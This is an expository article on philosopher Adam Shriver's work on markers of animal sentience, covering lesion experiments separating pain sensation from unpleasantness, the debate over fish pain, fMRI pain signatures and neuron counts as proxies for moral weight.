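# Adam Shriver on behavioural and neural markers of sentience

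## Shriver's question: which similarities to humans are evidence of suffering?

A marker of sentience is an observable feature of an animal's behaviour, body or brain that researchers take as evidence that the animal can feel pain or pleasure. Nobody can observe another creature's pain directly, so every judgement about whether a hen, a trout or a lobster suffers relies on markers. Most of them are similarities to humans, the one species whose members can describe what they feel. But every animal resembles humans in some ways and not others, and it is hard to know which similarities are evidence of suffering. The philosopher Adam Shriver has worked on that problem since 2005.

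Shriver studied philosophy at Iowa State and Texas A&M, then took his doctorate in the philosophy-neuroscience-psychology program at Washington University in St. Louis. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) lists fellowships at the University of Pennsylvania, at British Columbia in 2017 and at Oxford from 2018 to 2020. He then worked with Rethink Priorities on its Moral Weight Project, which studied how to divide resources between species and ran from May 2021 to October 2022. Rethink Priorities' *Adam Shriver* page lists his reports on neuron counts and on the severity and duration of pain. In 2021 he also joined the Harkin Institute, a policy institute at Drake University in Iowa, and according to its page *Meet Dr. Adam Shriver* he became interim director of wellness and nutrition policy in 2022. He no longer holds that post. The Harkin Institute (2026) announced an interim replacement for its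 former director in June, and its page *Meet Victoria Brenton, MPH* now gives Brenton the title. Shriver has also written a Substack newsletter, Canary in a Cornfield. His author page, *Adam Shriver*, at the Iowa politics site Bleeding Heartland includes an essay from the newsletter about nitrates in the state's drinking water.

### Feeling harm and merely detecting it

Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Philosophers call this felt goodness or badness valence. Burning your tongue has negative valence, taking a warm bath has positive valence, and seeing a grey wall probably has none.

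Experiences can be neutral, so evidence that an animal is conscious is not enough to show that it can suffer. Panpsychists hold that all matter is conscious, but Shriver (2020) argues in *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience* that this would settle nothing of moral interest. Even if someone established that a hydrogen molecule is conscious to some degree, we could not tell whether its experience was pleasant, unpleasant or neither.

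Two sentient animals may also differ in how good or bad things can get for them. An individual's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare it can have at a given time. If a dog's worst agony is as bad as a person's but its greatest joy is milder, the dog has the smaller welfare range. Researchers at Rethink Priorities later used markers to try to quantify such differences.

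Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. Receptors called nociceptors respond to heat, strong pressure, torn skin and certain chemicals by setting off a nerve signal. Someone who touches a hot pan often pulls the hand away by reflex, a moment before feeling pain.

Nociception is a poor marker of suffering, although it looks convenient because so many animals have it. Shriver's master's thesis, *What's Wrong With Pain?* (2005), gives the example of the sea slug *Aplysia californica*, which withdraws its gill from harm through the interaction of three neurons. Headless cockroaches can learn to hold their legs above an electrified solution after repeated shocks.

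Someone who treats nociception as evidence of pain could answer that perhaps sea slugs, and even headless cockroaches, feel something. Shriver (2006), in *Minding Mammals*, therefore turns to a human case from the psychologist Euan Macphail. People with severed spinal cords still have nociception below the injury, and their paralysed limbs may still pull back from a source of damage. Unlike the cockroach, these people can report what they feel, and they say it doesn't hurt. The case shows that nociception can occur without the person feeling pain, though it doesn't rule out some experience in the cut-off part of the cord that the person couldn't report.

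Evidence that an animal also learns from harm is not enough to show that it suffers, either. Jim Grau, who sat on Shriver's thesis committee, has described how spinal cords detached from the brain learn responses that avoid noxious stimuli. This learning even has some of the subtler features of learning in whole animals, such as blocking, where a more conspicuous stimulus prevents learning about a fainter one.

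### Varner's argument by analogy

Shriver came to these questions from ethics. Many moral theories require anyone who judges a situation in one way to judge relevantly similar situations in the same way, a principle philosophers call universalizability. If a burn is bad for a child because of how it feels, then a burn that feels the same is bad for a pig. Applying the principle requires knowing which situations are relevantly similar, and for animals the usual method has been to argue by analogy.

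Gary Varner, the philosopher who chaired Shriver's thesis committee, put the general form of such arguments roughly like this:

1. Members of group X have features a, b, c and so on up to m, and they also have feature n.
2. Members of group Y have features a to m.
3. So members of group Y probably have feature n as well.

Put humans for X, trout for Y and sentience for n, and the features a to m become a list of markers. Varner compiled his list from four reviews of the scientific evidence. It asks whether the animal has:

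- nociceptors;
- a brain;
- connections between the nociceptors and the brain;
- endogenous opioids, the painkilling substances that a body makes for itself;
- responses to injury that resemble human ones;
- responses to known painkillers that resemble human ones.

The chart in Varner's book *In Nature's Interests?* (1998) was based on fairly demanding behavioural tests: whether an animal acts to limit damage to its body, whether it refuses to go through a painful procedure a second time, and whether it can learn to associate a harmless event with a painful one. Mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish did well. So did cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, but most other invertebrates did not. Varner initially concluded from the chart that most vertebrates are probably sentient, cephalopods may well be, and other invertebrates probably are not.

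David DeGrazia had reached almost the same conclusion in *Taking Animals Seriously* (1996) with a somewhat different list. It included a receptor for benzodiazepines, a class of drugs that reduce anxiety. Researchers had found the receptor in seventeen vertebrate species and in none of the five invertebrates they examined. To support the inference, DeGrazia also argued that similar behaviour probably has similar causes, because humans share an evolutionary history with the animals that behave most like them and evolution tends to keep systems that work.

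Agreement between two lists is limited evidence, because a list can get longer without making the argument any better. In Shriver's deliberately silly example, chickens, turkeys, pheasants and cattle are all animals that people eat, and the first three hatch from eggs, so cattle probably do too. The argument fails because being good to eat has nothing to do with hatching, and a dozen more similarities of that sort would not help.

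Colin Allen, a philosopher of animal cognition who was also on the thesis committee, raised two objections to Varner's argument. One is that such lists go out of date. Between Varner's argument and Allen's critique of it, researchers found nociceptors in several more species. Shriver describes a general trend of species turning out to have capacities that people had assumed they lacked, so an empty box in a chart may mean only that nobody has looked. Varner answered that people have to decide now how to treat animals, and can only use the evidence that exists. Shriver accepts this as far as it goes, but worries about what happens to the animals excluded by a line drawn too early.

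Allen's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that any animal will also differ from humans, including in parts of the nervous system involved in pain. A sceptic can therefore answer every list of similarities with a list of differences. For example, fish have nociceptors but no neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain. Counting similarities and differences will not settle who is right. Allen argued that we need a theory that explains why certain features should accompany conscious experience.

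Allen's demand is hard to meet in full. In 2020 Shriver still thought that no theory of consciousness had anything close to compelling evidence behind it. He added that finding the correct theory would mean discovering the neural correlates of sentience, the brain processes that go with feeling good or bad. Without such a theory, he pointed out, one could also doubt that other people are sentient. If Allen's demand had to be met in full first, nobody could draw any conclusions about animals. The 2006 paper tries only to give a theoretical reason for caring about one particular kind of similarity.

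### Pain that the patient does not mind

The reason comes from an old medical puzzle. Some patients on morphine report that they still feel their pain but no longer mind it as much. Daniel Dennett discussed these reports in a 1978 paper, *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*, and noticed that they clash with two things nearly everyone believes: that "a pain is something we mind", and that we know when we are having one. Shriver sets out the clash as an argument, whose basic form he credits to the philosopher William Robinson. Applied to a single patient, it runs:

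1. A pain is an experience that the person who has it minds.
2. Anyone who thinks they are having a pain is having a pain.
3. This patient thinks she is having a pain.
4. So she is having a pain (from 2 and 3).
5. So she is having an experience that she minds (from 1 and 4).

Yet she tells her doctor that she does not mind it. Either she is wrong about her own experience, or one of the two ordinary beliefs is wrong.

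In a post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Pain for Ethicists* series, Shriver mentions that accounts similar to those from morphine patients also come from people who have had a cingulotomy, an operation on the anterior cingulate cortex that surgeons have used to treat terminal cancer pain, and from a very few people with damage to the insula, another brain region. The reports deserve some trust, and are harder to blame on the patient, because people with such different histories describe the same odd state.

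Pain signals travelling up from the spinal cord split into at least two pathways with different functions. The lateral pathway carries the sensory dimension of pain, meaning where it is, how intense it is, and whether it burns or cuts. The affective dimension, meaning how unpleasant the pain is and how strongly the person wants to be rid of it, depends on the medial pathway, which includes the anterior cingulate cortex. The medial pathway has far more opiate receptors than the lateral one, which would explain why morphine makes pain much less unpleasant but only slightly dulls the sensation.

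On this account, Dennett's two beliefs are both true, but of different sides of pain. The patient knows she is having a pain because the sensory side is intact. People ordinarily mind the affective side, which the drug has dulled. The argument fails because the word "pain" means different things in the first and second premises.

This raises a problem for Varner's list. An animal's nervous system could leave it permanently in the condition of the morphine patient, able to register where an injury is and how severe, but not bothered by it. Such an animal could meet every anatomical criterion, with nociceptors, a brain, connections between them and its own opioids, and still not suffer, because minding is the part of pain closest to what we mean by suffering. A useful marker therefore has to track whether the animal minds the pain, since one that tracks only the detection of injury, or even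 the felt sensation of it, can be present in an animal that isn't suffering.

This certainly damages the anatomical part of the list, and in 2006 Shriver explicitly confined himself to that part. It does less damage to the behavioural items. An animal that refuses to go back for a second painful procedure looks very much as if it minded the first one, and Shriver remarks that minding a sensation often makes us want to avoid it in future. He takes up Allen's suggestion that conscious experience may have a role in more complex kinds of learning, such as some forms of operant learning, in which an animal learns from the consequences of its own actions. But Grau's spinal cords also learned to avoid harm, even though they were disconnected from the brain. So some avoidance is probably a sign that the animal minds the sensation and some is not, and the two can look alike from the outside.

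Some sceptics hold that no outside evidence could ever show that rats are conscious. Shriver replies that this shows only that we cannot be certain, and that certainty is the wrong standard. Descartes could not prove that he was awake, but it was still reasonable for him to think so. Peter Carruthers, a more serious opponent, holds that an experience is conscious only if it is available to higher-order thoughts, which are thoughts about one's own mental states, and he doubts that animals have them. Shriver objects that it is unclear what research could confirm or refute this theory, whereas a proposed link between pain and certain kinds of learning can be tested. That is a fair complaint about method, but a theory can be hard to test and still be true. Shriver concedes in his thesis that his arguments challenge the sceptics to supply scientific detail but do not defeat them.

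What it means to mind a pain is also unsettled. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre post, Shriver suggests that the unpleasantness of pain might be a distinctive feeling, a desire for the sensation to stop, or a change in how the pain holds one's attention. The answer affects how much behaviour can reveal. The right kind of avoidance is close to minding itself if minding a pain is just being moved to get away from it, but is at best a symptom if minding is a separate feeling. Shriver leaves the question open and doubts that philosophers can answer it by reflection alone.

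Experimenters don't have to wait for the answer. If the unpleasantness of pain can be separated from the sensation, they should be able to remove the unpleasantness, leave the sensation intact and see which behaviours disappear. Shriver interprets the lesion experiments on rats and monkeys in this way.

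## Experiments on the unpleasantness of pain, in mammals and in fish

Rats cannot report whether pain still bothers them. If a brain lesion changes a rat's behaviour, the best reason to think it has removed the unpleasantness of pain is that similar damage does so in people, who can describe the change.

### People who lose one side of pain

Fuchs, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing*, report that a cingulotomy weakens a patient's emotional response to a painful stimulus without affecting the ability to locate it. In one series, the operation gave significant relief to 22 of 35 patients with terminal cancer pain and 48 of 77 patients whose pain had other causes.

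Brain damage can also impair the sensory side of pain while leaving its unpleasantness. Ploner, Freund and Schnitzler (1999), in *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion*, examined a 57-year-old man after a stroke in the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and the sensory side of pain. When they stimulated his skin with a laser, he had a "clearly unpleasant" feeling "somewhere between fingertips and shoulder". He could not say what kind of feeling it was, exactly where it was or how strong it was. He is only one patient, but he should not have felt any unpleasantness if it were just a reaction to the sensory details of a pain.

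The psychologist Pierre Rainville and his colleagues tried to separate the unpleasantness of pain from its intensity in volunteers without brain damage. They hypnotised the volunteers, who then held a hand in painfully hot water, at 45 to 47.5°C, for a minute. *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation* (Rainville 1998) reports that suggestions about how much the pain would bother them changed their ratings of unpleasantness but barely changed their ratings of intensity. Suggestions about intensity changed both ratings.

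The group then repeated the procedure in a PET scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, using highly hypnotisable volunteers and water at 47°C or a neutral 35°C. In *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex*, Rainville, Duncan and colleagues (1997) found that activity in the cingulate rose and fell with unpleasantness, while activity in the primary somatosensory cortex did not change. In *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain*, Hofbauer, Rainville and colleagues (2001) used suggestions about the pain's intensity instead and found that the somatosensory activity did change.

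The two scanning results fit together less well than they seem to. Suggestions about intensity also changed how unpleasant the pain was, so a region that tracks unpleasantness should have responded to them. Rainville found only a small and statistically insignificant change in the cingulate, and concluded that the brain partially separates the two dimensions. Reviewers who searched for such studies in 2019 found only twelve that met their standards, and no compelling evidence in those twelve that hypnosis or other mental techniques can selectively change one dimension of pain. The case for two dimensions therefore rests more on the patients with brain damage and the morphine reports than on hypnosis.

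### Rats that stop avoiding pain

Perry Fuchs's laboratory at the University of Texas at Arlington designed a test that relies on rats' preference for the dark. LaGraize and colleagues (2004) tied off a spinal nerve in each rat, which made one hind paw abnormally sensitive, and put the rat in a box with a dark half and a light half. An experimenter pressed something against the sensitive paw whenever the rat was in the dark half and against the normal paw whenever it was in the light half, so the rat could protect its sore paw only by staying in the light.

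The injured rats spent 60 to 65 per cent of their time in the light. After the experimenters destroyed the anterior cingulate cortex, the figure fell to about 30 per cent, close to that of uninjured rats. But the rats still pulled the paw away at the same gentle pressure as before. They seemed to feel the stimulus but not to mind it enough to leave the dark.

Fuchs and colleagues also describe the opposite experiment, in which damage to the hind-paw area of the somatosensory cortex interfered with the rats' oversensitive withdrawal response, but the rats kept avoiding the dark half. These rats resemble Ploner's patient, who could not locate his pain but still disliked it.

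In Fuchs's box the stimulus continues while the rat chooses where to stand. Conditioned place aversion is a stricter test of learning, because the experimenter causes pain in one compartment and later lets the animal wander freely without pain. An animal that then stays away from that compartment has learned to avoid it. *Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral electro-acupuncture* reports results for rats that received a paw injection of formalin, an irritant. Time in the formalin compartment fell from 305 seconds to 184 in rats with an intact cingulate, but did not change significantly in rats with cingulate lesions (316 seconds to 365). *GABAergic cell transplants in the anterior cingulate cortex reduce neuropathic pain aversiveness* (2019) reports the same separation in mice between the unpleasantness of pain and its sensory side.

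Johansen and Fields (2004) showed that the cingulate can also create an aversion. They injected a chemical that excites neurons into the cingulate of rats while the rats were in a particular place, and the rats came to avoid that place although nothing had hurt their bodies. A drug that blocks the same kind of signal stopped rats from learning to avoid a place where they had received a painful stimulus.

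Shriver finds the same pattern in monkeys. Dong and colleagues (1996) trained monkeys to hold down a button for food while a device heated their skin. Letting go ended the heat but lost them the food, and above a certain temperature the monkeys let go. In another task they earned a reward by pressing a button when the heat dropped from painful to harmless. The researchers then damaged an area of the parietal cortex that sends signals to the insula. Afterwards the monkeys no longer let go to escape the heat, but in the second task they could still tell painful temperatures from harmless ones, which shows that they had not simply gone numb.

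### Could the lesions have done something else?

Fuchs and colleagues think it unlikely that rats without a cingulate mind the pain as much as ever but can't remember where it happened. Rats with cingulate damage learn visual discriminations normally and press a bar for food more often than intact rats do, and reported memory problems usually follow damage further back in the brain. The effects of Johansen and Fields's injections are also hard to explain as a failure of memory, since the injections produced learning that would not otherwise have occurred.

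Electric shocks are a bigger problem. Gao and colleagues (2004) found that cingulate lesions reduced rats' avoidance of a place where they had received formalin, but not of a place where they had received foot shocks. *Roles of the anterior cingulate cortex and medial thalamus* describes another experiment in which long-term avoidance of shock survived the lesions, and raises the possibility that the cingulate is more involved in lasting pain than in brief pain. Some older studies did find that cingulate damage impaired shock avoidance, and Fuchs and colleagues say that the reason for Gao's result is unknown. (Shriver's 2006 paper describes the stimulus in LaGraize's experiment as a shock. It was pressure on the paw, and given Gao's result the difference is not trivial.)

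A rat without a working cingulate can sometimes learn to avoid a place where it was shocked. Either other parts of its brain still make the shock unpleasant, which would help the case for fish pain, or an animal can learn to avoid a place without finding anything unpleasant, which would damage that case.

The cingulate affects more than the unpleasantness of pain. *Synaptic Plasticity in the Pain-Related Cingulate and Insular Cortex*, a review, includes experiments in which cingulate lesions reduced allodynia, which is pain from a normally harmless touch. The direction of the effect also varies. Electrical stimulation of the region made rats in Fuchs's laboratory avoid the painful side less, but in another laboratory it made mice freeze as if afraid. Different parts of the region may do different things. According to *Regional differences within the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2020), the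 rear part promotes the expression of unpleasantness in rats and the front part helps to suppress it.

### Why Shriver trusts avoidance more than reflexes and cries

Shriver (2016), in *Cortex necessary for pain — but not in sense that matters*, uses these experiments to rank behavioural markers. Paw withdrawal, tail flicks and vocalisations rank low because they do not appear to require conscious pain. They have also been poor predictors of whether a painkiller that works in animals will help patients. Conditioned place aversion ranks near the top. Many pain researchers think it predicts human pain better, and it tends to disappear after the same lesions and drugs that leave people saying they feel pain but don't mind it.

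Some human evidence also supports the ranking. *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) described six patients with pain asymbolia. In Klein and Duval's summary of the philosopher Nikola Grahek's account, people with this condition feel pain and recognise it as pain but have no urge to protect themselves. The six patients seemed unable to learn suitable escape or protective responses. We would expect this if people learn to avoid harm because they mind pain, but five of the six also failed to react to verbal threats, so they had lost more than the unpleasantness of pain.

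Shriver's low ranking of vocalisations is probably too sweeping, because the timing of a cry may matter more than whether the animal cried. A squeak during a shock may be a reflex, but *Regional differences within the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* treats cries that continue after a brief tail shock as a validated measure of unpleasantness in rats.

### Brian Key and the missing cortex

If the cingulate and insula make pain unpleasant in mammals, fish, which have neither, might not find pain unpleasant. In *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016), the neuroscientist Brian Key argued that the cortex is both necessary and sufficient for pain in humans, that conscious pain requires circuits that can amplify signals and integrate them across the brain, and that fish have no such circuits.

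Shriver had himself argued that certain cortical regions are necessary for pain in humans, and he still thought so in one sense. A person whose insula is disabled may be unable to find anything painful soon afterwards. But other parts of the brain might later take over its role, so it doesn't follow that nobody could ever feel pain without an insula. To rule out pain in fish, Key needs the claim that pain is never possible without the cortex. Shriver thinks the human evidence supports only the claim that certain cortical regions are necessary for pain at a particular time.

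He concentrates on the insula, because other studies had already shown that patients can feel new pains after damage to the cingulate, and Ploner's patient found the laser unpleasant despite his damaged somatosensory cortex. The main insula studies disagree with one another:

| Study | Damage | Pain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Berthier and colleagues (1988) | Insula on one side | Patients did not react normally to pain |
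| Damasio and colleagues (2013) | Extensive, insula on both sides | Still reported pain |
| Feinstein and colleagues (2015) | Extensive, insula on both sides, plus cingulate and amygdala | Still reported pain |
| Starr and colleagues (2009) | Insula on one side | Still reported both sensation and unpleasantness |

Key discounted the Damasio and Feinstein cases because some working insula might have survived and nobody had scanned the patients' brains during pain to check. Shriver replies that Berthier's patients, on whom Key relied, had much less damage, so Key was holding the studies that contradicted him to a stricter standard. Berthier's group had also described six people who already had asymbolia. All six had insula damage, but this doesn't show how many people with insula damage develop asymbolia.

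Starr and colleagues did scan patients' brains during pain, which is the check that Key had asked for. They applied a long painful stimulus to the side of the body opposite the lesion and detected no activity in the insula on either side of the brain, though a scanner can miss weak activity. The patients still reported that the stimulus hurt and was unpleasant. The scans also showed extra activity in the somatosensory cortex and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain. Starr's group suggested that these regions were compensating for the damage. Shriver adds that this could explain why the studies' results differ, since some patients' brains may have reorganised after the damage and others' may not.

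But the regions that seemed to take over are also cortex. Key can therefore say that pain needs a cortical network that keeps working when it loses a part. The insula studies don't refute this, and Shriver admits that they leave both options open. The most direct human test would be to study someone with no cortex at all. Some children with hydranencephaly, a condition that destroys most or all of the cortex before birth, laugh, cry and seem to recognise their parents. Defenders of Key's view answer that some cortex may remain, or that the children, who cannot say whether they feel anything, are not conscious.

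Other critics rejected Key's starting point, that human pain depends on the cortex. Devor, a pain researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, pointed out that stimulating the cortical areas associated with pain rarely causes pain, and that epileptic seizures almost never begin with it. By contrast, cortical damage and stimulation strongly and reliably affect sight, hearing and touch. If Devor is right, the role of the cortex in human pain is too uncertain to support a conclusion about fish.

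### Does the cortex make possible any pain behaviour that fish lack?

Shriver proposes to settle the matter by looking at behaviour. His argument has roughly this form:

1. Learned avoidance of places is among the best measures of pain in mammals that cannot speak.
2. Fish learn to avoid places too.
3. Nobody has identified another behaviour that the pain regions of the mammalian cortex make possible and that fish lack.
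4. Conscious pain makes some difference to what animals do.
5. So other brain regions in fish probably do the job that the cingulate and insula do in mammals.

The fourth step is meant to block the reply that mammals have conscious pain and fish have the same behaviour without it. Shriver thinks it would be strange if mammals had evolved the ability to feel their injuries without gaining any new responses to injury. He calls his conclusion cautious and allows that research on the mechanisms in fish could overturn it.

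In *Pain in parallel*, Godfrey-Smith (2016) uses octopuses to support the idea that lacking a mammalian circuit doesn't show that an animal lacks the circuit's function. An octopus with a crushed arm grooms and guards the wound, much as a mammal might. But the last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals probably lived more than 600 million years ago and had a simple nervous system, so the two groups must have evolved the circuits for this behaviour separately. Godfrey-Smith does not claim to know whether octopuses or fish feel pain.

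The weakest part of Shriver's argument is the inference from shared behaviour to shared feeling. Two animals can do the same thing by different means, and perhaps only one of those means involves feeling anything. In Jim Grau's experiments, spinal cords disconnected from the brain learned to avoid shocks, presumably without suffering. A spinal cord can't learn to avoid a place, because it can't see or smell where it is. Place aversion therefore requires more than shock avoidance does, but it might only require better perception and memory.

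In rats we have an extra reason to connect place aversion with unpleasantness, because it often disappears when experimenters damage the cingulate, a region tied to unpleasantness in people. Nobody can repeat that experiment on fish, because they have no cingulate. Fish do learn to avoid a part of the tank where they have received shocks, though hungry ones will go back in for food. This is hard to interpret as a sign of unpleasantness, because shock avoidance survived cingulate lesions in Gao's rats. It would help to know whether some lesion in a fish's brain abolishes place aversion but leaves reflexes intact. Such a lesion would at least show that fish, too, have one system for detecting harm and another for being motivated by it.

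Shriver tries to strengthen the link to consciousness with trace conditioning. In ordinary delay conditioning, a signal such as a tone is still on when the unpleasant event arrives. In trace conditioning, the signal ends before the event begins, so the animal has to link the two across a gap. Clark and Squire (1998) found that people learned across the gap only if they were aware of how the signal and the event were related, whereas delay conditioning did not require awareness. In *Rapid synaptic potentiation within the anterior cingulate cortex mediates trace fear learning*, Descalzi and colleagues (2012) then tied trace learning about painful events to the cingulate.

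Later work has cast doubt on Clark and Squire's contrast. Peter Lovibond and colleagues reported in 2011 that delay conditioning, too, appeared only in people who had noticed the relationship. In 2009, Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues found trace conditioning in some patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. Those patients may have been more conscious than anyone had realised, or trace conditioning may not require consciousness. Either way, Clark and Squire measured whether people knew that one event predicted another, and people can know this even when neither event is pleasant or unpleasant. Trace conditioning is therefore at most a marker of consciousness, and does not show that an animal suffers.

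The psychologist Stuart Derbyshire agrees with Key about fish but abandons much of Key's argument. In *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain*, Derbyshire (2016) allows that circuits below the cortex might support an immediate, raw kind of pain. He thinks the cortex is clearly necessary only for explicitly felt pain, which the subject knows about. But raw pain that feels bad to the fish is suffering in the sense that matters to Shriver, even if the fish doesn't know that it is in pain, and "pain" is a misleading word for a state that feels like nothing. Derbyshire's position therefore supports Key's only if nothing can feel bad without explicit knowledge, a philosophical claim that lesion studies can't establish.

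The dispute over fish is still open. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of scientists and philosophers launched in April 2024, describes conscious experience as at least a realistic possibility in all vertebrates, including fish. Ben Diggles and other sceptics object that the current behavioural criteria are so lenient that hardly any organism would fail them. The two sides also disagree about the experiments. Lynne Sneddon found that fish with acid in their lips rocked, rubbed their mouths on the tank and ate less, and that a painkiller reduced these effects. Newby and Stevens did not get the same results, and Sneddon answered that they had used different acid doses and tanks.

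## Brain measurements: pain biomarkers and neuron counts

The dispute over fish continues partly because an animal might avoid a place without minding what happened there. A biomarker is a measurable physical property that reliably indicates a state such as pain. If researchers found a biomarker for pain in the nervous system, they would not have to guess what the avoidance means.

A good pain biomarker is sensitive, meaning it shows up whenever the animal is in pain, and specific, meaning it doesn't show up otherwise. A fast heartbeat isn't specific, because exercise also causes it. To compare how bad different pains are, researchers would also need a reading that rises with the unpleasantness of the pain and means the same thing in every animal.

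### Wager's brain-scan signature

Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, came closer to this than anyone had before. In four studies, they heated the forearms of 114 healthy volunteers while scanning their brains with fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. In the first study, they used machine learning to find the pattern of activity that best predicted how painful people said the heat was. The pattern covers many regions, including the cingulate, the insula and the thalamus. More activity predicts more pain in some places and less pain in others.

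The researchers then tested this "signature" on new people. Shriver's texts put its accuracy at over 90 per cent in one place and 95 per cent in another, but the paper's figures vary with the test:

| Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity | Picking the more painful of two scans of one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful heat or warmth, first study (20 people) | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Painful heat or warmth, second study (33 people) | 93% | 93% | 100% |
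| Painful heat or warmth, third study (40 people) | 85% | 78% | 93% |
| Painful heat or a photograph of an ex-partner, third study | 85% | 73% | 95% |

Participants in the third study had recently been through a breakup and still felt rejected. The signature wrongly classified 27 per cent of their responses to the ex-partner's photograph as physical pain. This study is the best guide to how well the signature would work on a new person, because the researchers kept the cut-off from the first study, whereas in the second they set a new one to suit a different scanner.

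In the fourth study an opioid, remifentanil, roughly halved the response, whether or not people knew they were receiving it. The signature has also had some success beyond healthy volunteers. *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo* (2022) reports that it responded to an anti-inflammatory drug in people with osteoarthritis of the knee. But Wager told Scientific American that his group had found "just one ingredient" of pain. He and his colleagues warn in their paper that other kinds of pain may need other signatures, and that a missing signature would not rule out pain in someone whose brain produces it in an unusual way. The second warning applies especially to fish, which have no cingulate or insula.

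Shriver would also want to know whether the signature tracks the unpleasantness of pain or only the sensation, which these four studies cannot show. According to *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation*, the two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation above 0.9, and Wager's experiments did not separate them.

The signature may not even carry over to other human measures of pain. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* (2024) found that existing signatures could not predict how much pain people showed on their faces. Brain responses to harmful stimuli also differ between infants and adults. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* describes earlier scans in which such stimuli activated broadly similar regions in both groups, but in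 infants they also activated the hippocampus and produced no reported activity in the amygdala.

### Adding up the pain of a lifetime

In April 2023 Shriver and his colleague William McAuliffe led a workshop at the University of British Columbia for pain scientists, animal welfare scientists and philosophers. They wanted to know whether farmed animals suffer more from brief, severe pain, such as that caused by hanging in shackles at slaughter, or from milder pain that lasts much longer, such as that caused by lameness. A biomarker could help if it gave a number for how bad the pain was at each moment, because researchers could add up those numbers over the animal's life.

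Participants in Rethink Priorities' *“Dimensions of Pain” workshop* knew of no such biomarker, and most doubted that anyone would develop one from brain activity. Researchers using current methods have not found brain areas with the required sensitivity and specificity, and many cognitive scientists think that different areas can produce the same mental state.

Even a promising candidate biomarker would be hard to check in animals. Wager could compare his pain signature with what people said they felt. Hens can't report what they feel, so researchers would have to compare a hen's biomarker with her behaviour, even though they wanted the biomarker because behaviour is ambiguous.

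One of the participants, Gregory Corder, had already studied how individual neurons respond to pain, which brain scans can't show. In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2019) fixed tiny microscopes to the heads of nine mice and watched neurons in the basolateral amygdala, part of a region involved in emotion. About 24 per cent of the active neurons responded to painful heat, cold or pinpricks. Some of these also responded to other unpleasant things, such as bitter tastes and loud noise, but about 6 per cent of all the neurons they watched responded only to pain.

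The researchers then engineered mice so that a drug would silence the neurons that pinpricks had activated. Under the drug, the mice still pulled their paws away from a pinprick, but they tended the paw less and tried less to escape. On a track that ran from painfully cold to painfully hot, they entered the painful zones more often and stayed there longer. The drug did not change their anxiety on a raised maze or stop them from learning to prefer sugar water, so it had not simply made them calm or listless.

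These results resemble those from cingulate lesions in rats, but they concern a particular set of neurons. More activity in those neurons went with stronger pain behaviour. Brain scans are too coarse to pick out such neurons, which could explain why scans have not yielded a reliable biomarker. *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a 2025 review, still cites the experiment as evidence that the amygdala helps turn the detection of harm into an emotional response.

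These amygdala neurons are a long way from providing a measure of pain that works across species. Corder's group identified them by their activity in each mouse, and it isn't clear which neurons in a trout would correspond to them, or how to compare their activity with a mouse's. They may not be essential to pain in every human, since Feinstein's patient still reported pain after damage that included the amygdala.

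### Weighing animals by their neurons

Researchers can estimate the number of neurons in a brain far more easily than they can measure pain, so several writers have suggested neuron counts as a rough proxy for how much an animal's welfare should matter. Shriver examined the idea for the Moral Weight Project in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*.

Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears suggested in 2020 that economists could use neuron counts to estimate how much well-being different species are capable of, much as they use consumption to estimate human well-being. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill proposed weighting animals' interests by neuron count as "a very rough heuristic". In a draft of the book, he concluded that the weighted interests of farmed animals are fairly small compared with those of humans.

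The blogger Scott Alexander used cortical neuron counts to help compare eating beef with eating chicken. A cow provides as many calories as about 135 chickens, so people who eat beef instead of chicken kill far fewer animals. Alexander found that beef was still the better choice if one cow counted as much as 20 chickens.

Shriver illustrates the method with a choice between raising the welfare of 10 people and raising the welfare of 5,000 chickens, by 2 units each. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, a ratio of roughly 390 to 1. Each unit of chicken welfare therefore counts for 1/390, or 0.002564, of a unit of human welfare:

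- People: 10 × 2 = 20
- Chickens: 5,000 × 2 × 0.002564 = 25.64

So the method favours the chickens, as it does whenever there are more than 3,900 of them. Shriver's report gives their total as 12.82 and says that the method favours the people, apparently because he forgot to multiply by the 2 units. The mistake makes the method appear to give chickens less weight than it does, but his objections to neuron counts don't depend on this calculation.

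### Four ways more neurons might matter

These writers all treat neuron counts as a proxy for moral weight, not as moral weight itself. A proxy needs a reason to expect the two to be related, and Shriver found so few explicit arguments that he had to reconstruct them. More neurons might make an animal more intelligent, give it more conscious subsystems, intensify how good or bad its experiences feel, or enable it to do things that require a certain number of neurons.

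The argument from intelligence has two premises, that animals with more neurons are more intelligent and that more intelligent animals have more moral weight. Shriver doubts both. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans. Bees have very few, but they play and can recognise objects across different senses. How much a brain can process also depends on the connections between its neurons, the distances between them and how fast the neurons can fire, and some of these factors give small brains an advantage. Neuron counts are an attractive proxy for processing capacity because they are easy to measure, but nobody can yet measure all of these factors for a whole brain.

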